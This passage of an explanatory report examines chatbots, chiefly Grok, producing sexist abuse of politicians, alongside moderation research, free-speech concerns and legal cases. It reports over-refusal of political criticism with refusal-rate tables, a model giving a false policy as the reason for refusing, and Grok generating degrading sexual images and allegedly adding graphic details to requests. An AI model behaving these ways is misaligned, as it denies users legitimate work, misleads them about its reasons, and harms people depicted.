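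Meta had removed the American's image from Facebook automatically because it was already in a database of banned pictures. When a user reported the Indian woman's image on Instagram, nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, and Meta's system closed it. The system closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta removed the image only after the case reached the Board, which decided that neither picture should be on Meta's platforms. The Board also learned that Meta had relied on press coverage when it added the American's image to the database. The Indian woman's image had received none, so the more famous target was better protected.

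The Board recommended that Meta prohibit "non-consensual" sexualised images instead of "derogatory" ones. The change would matter for many of Grok's edits, because a flattering picture of Quill in lingerie might not count as derogatory even though she did not consent to it. Both of the Board's cases involved pictures posted by users, so they did not settle how Meta should treat a public post by its own chatbot. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes AI-generated content as an area of growing importance for the Board.

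### Language models as moderators

X trains its abuse detector on violations it has found in the past, so the detector may miss kinds of insult that earlier moderators overlooked. A large language model can read the platform's rules and apply them to a whole conversation, so it has a better chance of recognising why it is sexist to suggest that Quill's husband should check her sums. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that running such a model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Platforms therefore tend to use smaller models for most posts and the large one for doubtful cases. Large models can also summarise long threads for moderators and draft explanations of their decisions.

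Even people find implicit abuse hard to judge. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. Most of the toxic statements were implicit, and human raters agreed only moderately about which statements were harmful. Classifiers trained on the statements still became substantially better at detecting implicit toxicity.

In a comparison that Kath and colleagues cite, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML missed too much abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much text as abusive, probably because their safety training had made them cautious. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. All four are old, and newer models may do better. But if a platform switches models, different posts about Quill may stay up even though the rules have not changed.

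Readers also disagree about what is harmful. Yao (2024), also cited in the review, gave GPT-3.5 psychological profiles of individual readers and had it predict what each would find harmful. This raised its F1 score, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, by 1.5% to 4.4%. But when a profile clashed with a profane message, the model changed its prediction in up to 9% of cases. Profiles might help with filters that people set for themselves, but when a platform removes a public post, it removes it for every reader.

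Summaries carry a different risk because, according to Meguellati (2025), models that explain why a text is toxic often soften or omit the offensive words. A moderator who read only a summary might leave a sexual insult online because it was described as criticism of the minister's appearance.

Fontana and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to moderating Grok. Their human reviewer confirmed only 58% of the conversations that the open model Qwen3.5 had flagged. If X had automatically removed everything the model flagged, about four in ten removals would have been mistakes by the reviewer's standard.

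The researchers' check was too small to show reliably how many cases the model missed. In a sample of 200 conversations, the model found about 98% of the cases that human raters identified. The researchers had chosen the sample so that the model had flagged half of it, whereas it flagged only 5% of the full set. One missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce the 98% figure. If the model missed cases at that rate among the 47,000 unflagged conversations in the full set, it overlooked several hundred. A platform that used such a model would therefore need moderators to check a much larger sample of the posts it had let through.

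## How to stop abuse without blocking criticism and satire

Any filter that stops sexist abuse of politicians will also stop some criticism and satire, because software makes mistakes and people disagree about what counts as abuse. Free-speech advocates worry about both problems, and about who gets to decide.

### The free-speech objection

Rude language has always been part of politics, and society can protect it without approving of it. Calling a minister a pig conveys an anger that a polite sentence would not, and someone without a columnist's vocabulary may have no better way to express it. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, whom Von Wyl interviewed for Swissinfo about the Keller-Sutter complaint, argues that protecting offensive speech is particularly important when it is political, "including speech about politicians".

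Politicians also have a personal interest in what counts as abuse. A government that can get a chatbot's words removed as abusive may use the same label for criticism that embarrasses it. Calvet-Bademunt sees the Swiss complaint as part of a broader trend in which scepticism about AI leads politicians to demand tighter rules. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes a February report by the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, which accused the European Commission of using EU law to make American companies restrict lawful political speech.

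Company filters also affect far more people than an editor's decision. A cartoonist whose newspaper rejects a crude drawing can try another newspaper, but a restriction trained into a popular model affects all its users, including those who use it through other companies' products. They may never learn that the restriction exists. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt argues that heavy restrictions on a chatbot's answers narrow the range of views its users can find, even when each answer goes to only one person.

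### Disputes in India, Turkey and Poland

Calvet-Bademunt's examples of the trend come from three countries and differ greatly. In February 2024 an Indian journalist shared Google Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were fascist. According to Nover's *A warning from India*, Gemini had replied that some experts thought so, and pointed to the ruling party's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of critics and violence against religious minorities. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister from that party, said the answer violated India's rules for online intermediaries and its criminal code.

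The journalist's own complaint was about bias. Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reported that Gemini had given no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on political topics, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. The government then issued an advisory, with an election months away. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) explains that the advisory required labels warning that AI systems are fallible and a pop-up asking users to accept that answers might be wrong.

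The complaint about unequal treatment was reasonable. But Gemini's answer was an attributed opinion with reasons, and a rule against abuse should allow that kind of political criticism.

On 9 July 2025, an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts for allegedly insulting Turkey's President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation (Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)). The order covered about 50 posts, and people in Turkey could still use Grok, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). In the same month, a court fined the investigative journalist Furkan Karabay for posts it considered insulting to the president. By March 2025, Turkish authorities had also opened at least 93 investigations under a 2022 disinformation law, and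 65 of the people they targeted were journalists. When officials already use such laws against journalists, a new case about a chatbot's insults deserves suspicion, even if the posts were crude.

The Polish dispute began in the same week, after Grok posted vulgar messages about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and offensive remarks about his wife, as Notes from Poland reported. The posts about Tusk, which Polskie Radio describes as responses to provocative requests, accused him of treason and of selling Poland's sovereignty for a job in the EU. One used a sexual slur normally aimed at women. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, asked the European Commission to investigate in a letter described in Heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*. He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. A ban would have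 stopped millions of people who had never used Grok from posting on X.

Gawkowski argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans and not to AI, Reuters (2025) reported. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre agrees that AI has no human rights, and told Index on Censorship that even if it had them, its hate speech would not be protected in Europe. But the people who prompt a chatbot and those who read its output do have rights. Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, also rejects rights for AI but considers it unrealistic to draw "a bright line between human expression and AI expression".

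A narrow rule against sexual degradation would have left Gemini's answer about Modi untouched. In Poland, it would have removed the slur but kept the claim that Tusk had sold out the country, which is harsh political criticism.

### Whether sexual degradation adds anything

The Swiss finance ministry denied that the Keller-Sutter case had anything to do with political debate, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg. Keller-Sutter later spoke of defending "values and convictions", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for 'decency' against Grok*. Decency is too broad a basis for a filter, because it could justify blocking almost any rude joke about a minister.

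Sexual content usually adds nothing to criticism of a public figure. One can test this by deleting the sexual part of a remark and checking what is lost. If a user writes that Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, has robbed pensioners, and adds a comment about her breasts, deleting that comment leaves the complaint about pensions intact. But a joke about a politician who preached marital fidelity while having an affair makes no sense without the affair, so a rule against sexual content needs room for exceptions.

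Supporters of a filter also argue that abuse drives women out of public debate, so tolerating it restricts speech too. The UN Women survey gives good reason to think that abuse silences some women, but no study has shown that restricting chatbots would bring them back.

How much refusals restrict users also needs testing. Someone whose chatbot refuses to write a sexual insult can still type one, so the refusal removes a writing aid without stopping the person from speaking. This argument is strong today for a one-line insult. It is weaker for a cartoon or a song, which many people could not make on their own, and it will weaken further if people come to rely on AI for most of their writing.

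The free-speech objection is convincing against bans on insults or offensive language, but much less convincing against a narrow ban on sexual degradation. Even a narrow ban can do harm, though, if the model generalizes too broadly from it, for example by treating criticism of leaders as risky.

### The Oversight Board's study of political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models refuse more often to criticise governments that punish their critics. In March, the Board sent seven types of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for opinions, and the other two asked for a justification of violence and a violent limerick.

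The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times, for a total of up to 4,000 requests for flyers and limericks.

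An automated classifier then sorted the replies into refusals and compliance, and matched human reviewers' decisions in 97% of a test sample. A limerick that did not criticize its target counted as a refusal.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests for criticism of the five permissive places and 34% of those for criticism of the five restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45%. All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where people may legally criticise any of these governments.

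The average conceals large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the ten.

| Model | Criticism, permissive places | Criticism, restrictive places | Violent content, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | Over 97% |
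| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | Over 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | Over 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | Over 97% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro wrote practically all the requested criticism of permissive governments and refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to criticise anyone, but they also produced violent content in more than a quarter of cases. The results suggest that developers can restrict abusive content without losing criticism, although the Board did not test sexual degradation.

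Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles III, but none of the five about Xi Jinping. In some refusals it cited a general policy against flyers about political leaders, which its other replies contradict. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable. Users who believe such an explanation may not realise that the model would have criticised a different leader.

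Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because the models refused about 24% of requests for criticism there, compared with 11% for the other four places the Board classes as permissive. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan. Local law cannot explain this, and the cause may be a general caution about subjects connected with China.

#### What the study leaves open

The Board does not know why the models behaved this way. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

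Concern for users' safety may also be a factor. Responses that advised against protesting mentioned risk in 57% of cases about restrictive governments and 12% of cases about permissive ones. That caution might help a user in Bangkok, but it makes little sense for one in Brisbane.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the Board used only ten places, which it picked by hand. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a range of 2.75 to 27. The Board used only English. It reached the models through APIs, with the cloud companies' extra filters switched off and a system prompt that told the models to follow instructions exactly. Ordinary chatbots may refuse more often. Developers have also released newer models since March.

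All ten leaders named in the study were men, so it cannot show whether models shield women in office from criticism, or whether attempts to prevent misogynistic abuse have caused them to do so.

The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a law or government pressure has influenced a refusal. This would address the worry about self-interested officials more directly than abandoning filters would. If a finance ministry asked a developer to block jokes about its budget, the public could find out.

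### How often eight chatbots refused controversial requests

The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (October 2025) gives the detailed results of the test in which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 controversial requests to each of eight models. The test covered a wider range of political opinions than the Board's study, on subjects such as reparations for racism, transgender athletes and the war in Ukraine. Of the requests, 24 asked for arguments for a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

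Grok 4 refused none of the requests, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 each refused 5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each 20%, Claude Sonnet 4 27% and Alibaba's Qwen3 47%. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3, refused any requests for arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied every argument but refused 42% of the requests for Facebook posts.

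In a smaller exercise in February 2024, Anthropic's model had refused 64% of requests, Google's 54% and OpenAI's 29%. All three companies' models refused less often in the later test, although the two sets of requests were not identical. The researchers sent each request only once, so small differences, such as the four-request gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, mean little.

The problem also extends beyond outright refusals. The report found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model answers but argues against the position the user asked it to support. A partial answer could have the same fault. If a user asked for a sexist attack on Quill's budget and got a balanced summary of her fiscal policy, the model would have replaced the user's opinion with the developer's.

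Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judged the companies' rules by a standard from international human rights law. A restriction should be clear and public, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and limit speech no more than necessary. Of the eight companies, only xAI had no rule on hate speech, and none of the other seven stated the aim of theirs. Google's ban on insulting others would probably also limit speech more than necessary, because it covers much ordinary political speech. A ban on sexually degrading an identifiable person is more likely to meet the standard, because a company can state its aim and the model can refuse the degrading part of a request while still helping with the rest of the criticism.

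### What a small error rate does to legitimate requests

Even a well-written rule needs software to apply it, and because abuse is rare, software with a small error rate can still flag more legitimate requests than abusive ones. Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests about public figures, and 1% of them are abusive. A classifier that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9,500 abusive requests and 19,800 legitimate ones.

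The classifier stops 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive requests and misses 500. It also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. The share of its flags that are right is

9,500 / (9,500 + 19,800) ≈ 32%

About two in three blocked users had therefore asked for something legitimate. That proportion depends heavily on how common abuse is. If a craze for roasts raised the share of abusive requests to 20%, 92% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. So a threshold that is too strict for a general chatbot may suit a reply bot that gets many abusive requests.

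The mistakes would also fall more heavily on users who request satire, because satire resembles abuse more than a question about pensions does. Suppose 30,000 of the legitimate requests are for satire and they receive half of the false flags. The classifier would then block 9,900 of them, about a third, even though it wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate requests overall.

A second check can correct many of these mistakes. Suppose a slower, more capable model reviews all 29,300 flagged requests and upholds the block for 90% of the abusive ones and, by mistake, 10% of the legitimate ones. The chatbot could instead give a partial answer to every flagged request. Suppose these answers contain abuse for 5% of the abusive requests and leave out something legitimate for 20% of the legitimate ones. The table assumes that every abusive request that gets past the safeguards receives an abusive reply.

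| Design | Abusive replies | Legitimate requests blocked or cut |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 0 |
| Block every flagged request | 500 | 19,800 |
| Block after a second check | 1,450 | 1,980 |
| Partial answer to every flagged request | 975 | 3,960 |

The second check allows 17,820 legitimate requests that would otherwise be blocked, but it also lets through 950 more abusive replies. This is worthwhile unless one abusive reply does more harm than about 19 wrongly blocked requests. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for a crude verse in a private chat, but they might not for a sexual image that a bot posts under a politician's photo.

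These gains depend on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both misread the same kinds of satire and the second confirms half of the false flags, 9,900 legitimate requests remain blocked. Developers should measure how the two checks perform together.

### Six hard cases

Some requests would remain difficult even with a perfect classifier, because people disagree about what the rule should be. The table classifies requests about fictional politicians by the five kinds of remark, from harsh criticism to false statements of fact.

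| Request | Kind of remark | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of Marta Quill as a fat pig eating pensioners' savings | Satire and vulgar insult | Draw it |
| A joke that Quill got the budget wrong because she is a woman | Misogynistic abuse mixed with criticism | Joke about the budget only |
| A sexual slur against Martin Quill, a male finance minister | Vulgar insult | Decline, as for Marta |
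| A bawdy limerick about Piers Holloway, a campaigner for marital fidelity who has admitted an affair | Satire of his conduct | Write it, without explicit detail |
| A realistic news report that Anil Derry took a bribe, which the user calls satire | False statement of fact | Offer a version too absurd to believe |
| A sketch in which a heckler makes sexist remarks to Senator Ines Falk and ends up looking a fool | Satire that contains misogynistic remarks | Write it in a private chat |

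The pig is crude, but it makes a point about greed, and a cartoonist could draw Martin the same way. A cautious developer might still leave out the fatness, as a remark about Quill's looks. Opinions would differ more if the user wanted Quill naked. Cartoonists sometimes draw politicians naked to suggest that they have been exposed, and a developer could reasonably allow this in an obvious drawing. Another could ban all nude images of real people, because that rule is simpler to enforce and an image model can easily turn a drawing into something that looks like a photo. Either rule should forbid a realistic picture of her naked.

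The joke about women and budgets is the easiest of the six. Without the sexism, there is still a budget to make fun of.

Martin's case reveals a gap in the five categories. A sexual slur against a man is not misogynistic abuse of him, even if it works by comparing him to a woman, as the one against Tusk did. The simplest solution is to ban sexual degradation whatever the target's sex, a rule that is easy to explain and to test with matched requests. This rule already helps women in politics more if they receive far more sexual abuse than men. Giving women stronger protection for that reason would be hard to defend to users.

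Holloway's affair is relevant because he has admitted it and he campaigned on fidelity. If it were only a rumour, the limerick could spread a false claim. If he had never campaigned on fidelity, some people would consider his private life off limits, while others would say voters may laugh at any minister's hypocrisy at home. A model should apply the same standard to a woman's affair, and a developer can check this by replacing his name with a woman's.

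If a reader takes the report of Derry's bribe for news, calling it satire does not help them. An absurd version, in which Derry accepts a lighthouse and three camels from a bank, is much safer. A developer could instead allow the realistic version with a clear label, as some satirical publications do, although labels are easily lost.

The sketch about Falk needs sexist lines to make fun of sexism, so a ban on sexist words would block it. A playwright who asks for the scene in a private chat should get it. A user of a reply bot could ask for the sketch as a pretext and then share only the heckler's lines, so the bot could reasonably offer a summary of the scene instead.

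## Who is legally responsible: the user, the developer or the platform

In March 2026 Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, filed a criminal complaint over a crude roast of her that a user had asked Grok to write. The Next Web dates the complaint to 20 March, but a spokesman for the Bern prosecutors told Bloomberg it was 24 March. The difference hardly matters, because Swiss law gives a victim three months to complain after learning who the suspect is.

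Keller-Sutter alleges defamation and insult by "persons unknown", because she knew the user only by an online name. Her spokesperson told Hirt and Luthi that prosecutors should also examine whether the people responsible at X knew, or even intended, that others could commit crimes with Grok, or whether they had breached their duty of care.

Bern prosecutors opened an investigation into insult and defamation that spring, Swissinfo reported in *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. In her first public comments on the complaint, Keller-Sutter called the case "of criminal relevance", according to Swissinfo. By early December 2026, neither charges nor a decision to drop the case appear to have become public.

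### Insult and defamation in Swiss law

The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) has three offences against a person's honour and a fourth for people who let unlawful material appear. The table gives the rules as of January 2024.

| Offence | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult (Article 177) | An attack on someone's honour in words, pictures or gestures | 90 daily penalty units |
| Defamation (Article 173) | Telling a third person that someone did something dishonourable, or spreading such a claim | A monetary penalty |
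| Wilful defamation (Article 174) | The same, by someone who knows that the claim is untrue | Three years in prison |
| Failure to prevent publication (Article 322bis) | Letting an unlawful publication appear, as the person responsible for it | Three years in prison, or the author's penalty if that is lower; a fine for negligence |

A daily penalty unit is an amount of money that the court sets according to the offender's means. If a user calls Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, useless and adds an obscenity, that may be an insult. If the user writes that she took a bribe, that may be defamation, or wilful defamation if the user knows the claim is false. Someone accused of ordinary defamation can usually avoid punishment by proving that the claim was true or that they had substantial grounds to believe it.

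The expletives about Keller-Sutter and her work fit the offence of insult much better than defamation, unless the post also accused her of something specific. Hirt and Luthi mention a prison sentence of up to three years for a person responsible for publication who deliberately fails to stop offensive material. But that person cannot receive a heavier penalty than the author, so the limit for insult alone would be 90 daily penalty units.

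### Who could be guilty in the Keller-Sutter case

The user faces the greatest legal risk because they asked for the insults and, on the best-supported account, then published them. Deleting a post does not undo a completed offence. A professor at the University of St. Gallen also considers the user most at risk, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok*, although there is no clear case law.

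The user could still argue that Grok wrote the words. The article on defamation covers people who spread someone else's accusation, but the article on insult has no such clause. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that someone who prompts a chatbot for an insult and posts it has personally attacked the victim's honour, which seems a reasonable reading. The rule on incitement fits less well because it requires another person, not a chatbot, to commit the offence.

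X's liability depends partly on whether prosecutors can find the user. When an offence consists of publishing something in a medium, Article 28 normally makes only the author liable. The editor is liable only if the author is unknown or beyond the reach of Swiss courts, and if there is no editor, the person responsible for publication is liable instead. In March, when only the user's screen name was known, X might have seemed liable under this rule. Since then, the user has spoken to a newspaper, and Swissinfo describes him as a Swiss pensioner. If a court treats him as the author and can try him, Article 28 would not make X liable in his place.

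If a court instead treated Grok as the author, no one could prosecute it, and prosecutors might turn to whoever is responsible for publication at X. It is unclear whether anyone at a social network has that role for a post that no employee saw in advance. The user also deleted the post within two days, which left X little time to react to a report.

People at X or xAI could also be guilty of complicity, which means deliberately helping someone else commit an offence. Under Swiss law, people act deliberately even if they only regard a result as possible and accept it. By 10 March the company certainly knew that Grok could write vile posts, because the British government had condemned some days earlier. But X had told a parliamentary committee that its engineers were working to prevent more, which suggests that it did not simply accept them. Prosecutors would probably need internal documents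 to settle this, and most are presumably in the United States.

Prosecutors can pursue the companies without a second complaint from Keller-Sutter, because a victim's complaint about one participant allows them to pursue every participant.

### Insults and false claims in the United States

An American minister in Keller-Sutter's position would probably have no case. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech told Swissinfo that offensive speech about politicians "receives greater legal protection" in the United States. The First Amendment protects crude opinions, including many that Swiss law would punish as insults. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's obscene parody of a well-known preacher because no reasonable reader would have taken it for fact. A sexist roast of Quill would have much the same protection if it contained no threat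 and no false claim that readers might believe.

A false claim about a bribe can be defamatory, but a public figure would still find it hard to win a lawsuit over it. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue for defamation have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The US Supreme Court later applied the same test to other public figures.

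Chatbots make fault difficult to prove. Suppose a user asks Grok for a vulgar paragraph about Quill, and Grok falsely adds that she took a bribe. The user may believe the claim and repost it. xAI's staff never saw the sentence, so they did not know it was false. The accusation is serious, but perhaps nobody had the degree of fault that American law requires. Quill's case improves if she reports the error and Grok repeats it, because xAI then knows about it. In Switzerland, the user who spread the claim would have to show good grounds for believing it, and a roast he requested from a chatbot is a poor source.

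No court appears to have made a developer pay for a chatbot's false statement about a public figure. In the US, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT made up accusations about him, but a Georgia court dismissed the case because he had not shown sufficient fault. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled before a court decided whether it was liable. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that no AI defamation case anywhere had reached a final judgment, which can be true only if dismissals like Walters's are not counted.

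Both men complained about errors that nobody had requested. Prompted abuse may be easier to prove against the user, because someone who tells a chatbot to invent a crime knows the accusation is false.

### Whether platform immunity covers a chatbot's own words

American platforms also have a defence that European platforms don't have in the same form. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user writes a false claim about Quill and posts it on X, Quill can sue the user but usually not X.

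It is much harder to say that someone else provided a claim when Grok wrote it. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argues that when users ask Grok to check a video, its answer may count as separate information that the platform produced, even if the video came from a user. It compares this with *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court allowed claims against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. Lawfare adds that no court has yet set out a clear rule for such answers.

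The company's claim to immunity could depend heavily on how much the user contributed. If a user plants a false accusation in a profile and has Grok repeat it word for word, as happened to Elon Musk in August 2026, most of the information comes from the user. The company's claim is much weaker if the user asks only for something vulgar and Grok supplies the accusation.

Two rulings about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms distinguish between spreading illegal content and helping to create it. The same judge issued both on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Finnegan. In *Suddeth*, scammers had used people's likenesses to promote investments, and Meta's algorithms had allegedly spread the advertisements. The judge found Meta immune because the scammers alone had chosen the illegal content and Meta's tools were neutral. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI had helped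 create the advertisements, and the judge did not extend immunity to that help.

Finnegan reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs' claims could proceed, but *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, and that the ruling binds no other court. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, nevertheless recommends that platforms keep hosting content separate from generating it, whereas a reply bot does both.

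In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that had denied it immunity. A company in that region that loses the immunity argument early may therefore have to go through years of litigation and hand over internal documents before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

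Claimants can also sue over the product's design rather than over publishing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida court refused to dismiss claims over a minor's allegedly harmful conversations with a chatbot, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court found it plausible that the company had a duty to guard against foreseeable risks. The best-known lawsuit by a politician over AI images relies on a similar argument about design.

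### Jess Asato's case against xAI

On 3 June 2026 the British Labour MP Jess Asato, who had publicly criticised Musk and Grok, sued xAI at the High Court in London. Her claim concerns material that users had Grok make of her in January (Stanciuc 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). The material included pictures of her in a bikini and an explicit video that, according to her filing, showed someone drugging her with chloroform and preparing to sexually assault her. Users then shared and discussed the images on X and used them to make more.

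Asato's first ground is misuse of private information. An English court asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether that expectation outweighs other people's freedom of expression. Her second ground is data protection law, which governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. On both grounds, she argues that the company is responsible even though users wrote the requests.

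She wants damages, a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully, and an order requiring it to comply with the law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she specified part of the order, which would require "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI would have to choose the measures. A face check would require it to store her biometric data, even though she is suing it over her data.

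The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October, which Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) summarises. It says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the images it left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it did not decide what users put in their prompts. It also disputes her right to the order she wants.

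The privacy argument is weaker for obviously fake pictures, because they reveal no real facts about Asato's body. But English courts have accepted since *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that false information can be private too. The company's test focuses on whether viewers believe the picture, though an obvious fake can also humiliate her.

xAI's data protection argument has a different weakness. The law places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and more than one party can share that role. A user chose to sexualise Asato, but xAI chose the model, its training data and its safeguards. On 19 November, Asato said the company had admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", took images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls. If the evidence confirms this, it will be hard to attribute the pictures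 to users alone. However, this is Asato's account of the admissions, and the court has not yet ruled.

A successful data protection claim could help people whom chatbots insult in writing, because an insult that names a politician is also information about an identifiable person. A court would have to weigh the claim against freedom of expression, and the law has exceptions for journalism and art. A successful claim based only on privacy would help less, since a rude paragraph about Quill's budget reveals nothing private.

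### Court orders and investigations in Europe

A Dutch court acted faster than the one in London. In late March 2026, it ordered xAI and Grok not to generate or distribute images that undress adults or children, or that show them in sexualised poses with little or no clothing, according to Hirt and Luthi. The order covers many of the swimwear edits that a ban on nudity would miss and protects people who have never sued, but it does not cover written insults.

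British and EU regulators are investigating X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act and can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. The Act's main duties towards adults concern illegal content. This can include a written threat against an MP, but usually not a vulgar insult, because insulting a politician is not in itself a crime in Britain.

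On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating how X had assessed Grok's risks. The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In principle, this law can cover insults, because it relies partly on each member state's definition of illegal content, and some member states criminalise insults. But the investigation arose from the sexualised images, and the law does not apply in Switzerland, so it would not have helped Keller-Sutter.

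French prosecutors have a broader case. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and asked Musk to attend a voluntary interview in April, The Next Web reported. Their suspicions include complicity in spreading images of child sexual abuse and the creation of sexual deepfakes, as well as Holocaust denial, which can consist entirely of text. Britain's data protection authority is examining whether personal data was mishandled to make sexualised images, which overlaps with Asato's second ground.

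On 20 November, Claims Journal reported that Grok was still under investigation in several countries. Any resulting fines, however large, will not go to the women in the pictures.

### Lawsuits by American states

In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in federal court in California. Miller (2026) noted in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test Section 230. Later that month, Baltimore became the first American city to sue xAI over Grok's images. On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary.

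The two states rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead their customers. This helps them against a Section 230 defense, because a company's promises about its own product are its own words. X had told the public it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, and in January 2026 it announced restrictions on editing images of real people. Virginia argues that some of these statements were false or misleading, since people could still make such images with Grok's app and website, according to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

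Oregon also alleges in its complaint that Grok's design lacked protections the state considers standard in the industry, including proper testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, and outside evaluation, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The state is seeking a civil penalty for each violation, a permanent court order and the company's allegedly ill-gotten profits.

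Oregon says xAI and X sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The increase could reflect more abuse or better detection. Both complaints also rely heavily on news reports, so the evidence may change once the states obtain the companies' internal records.

Neither suit concerns insulting text, and consumer law would probably work badly against it. Musk openly advertised Grok as rude, so users could hardly complain that the company had promised them politeness. Consumer law also mainly protects people who use a product, and a minister who has never used Grok could still be the target of many of its insults.

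### Two laws on sexualised images

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers real photos and "digital forgeries", including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission is responsible for enforcing that requirement.

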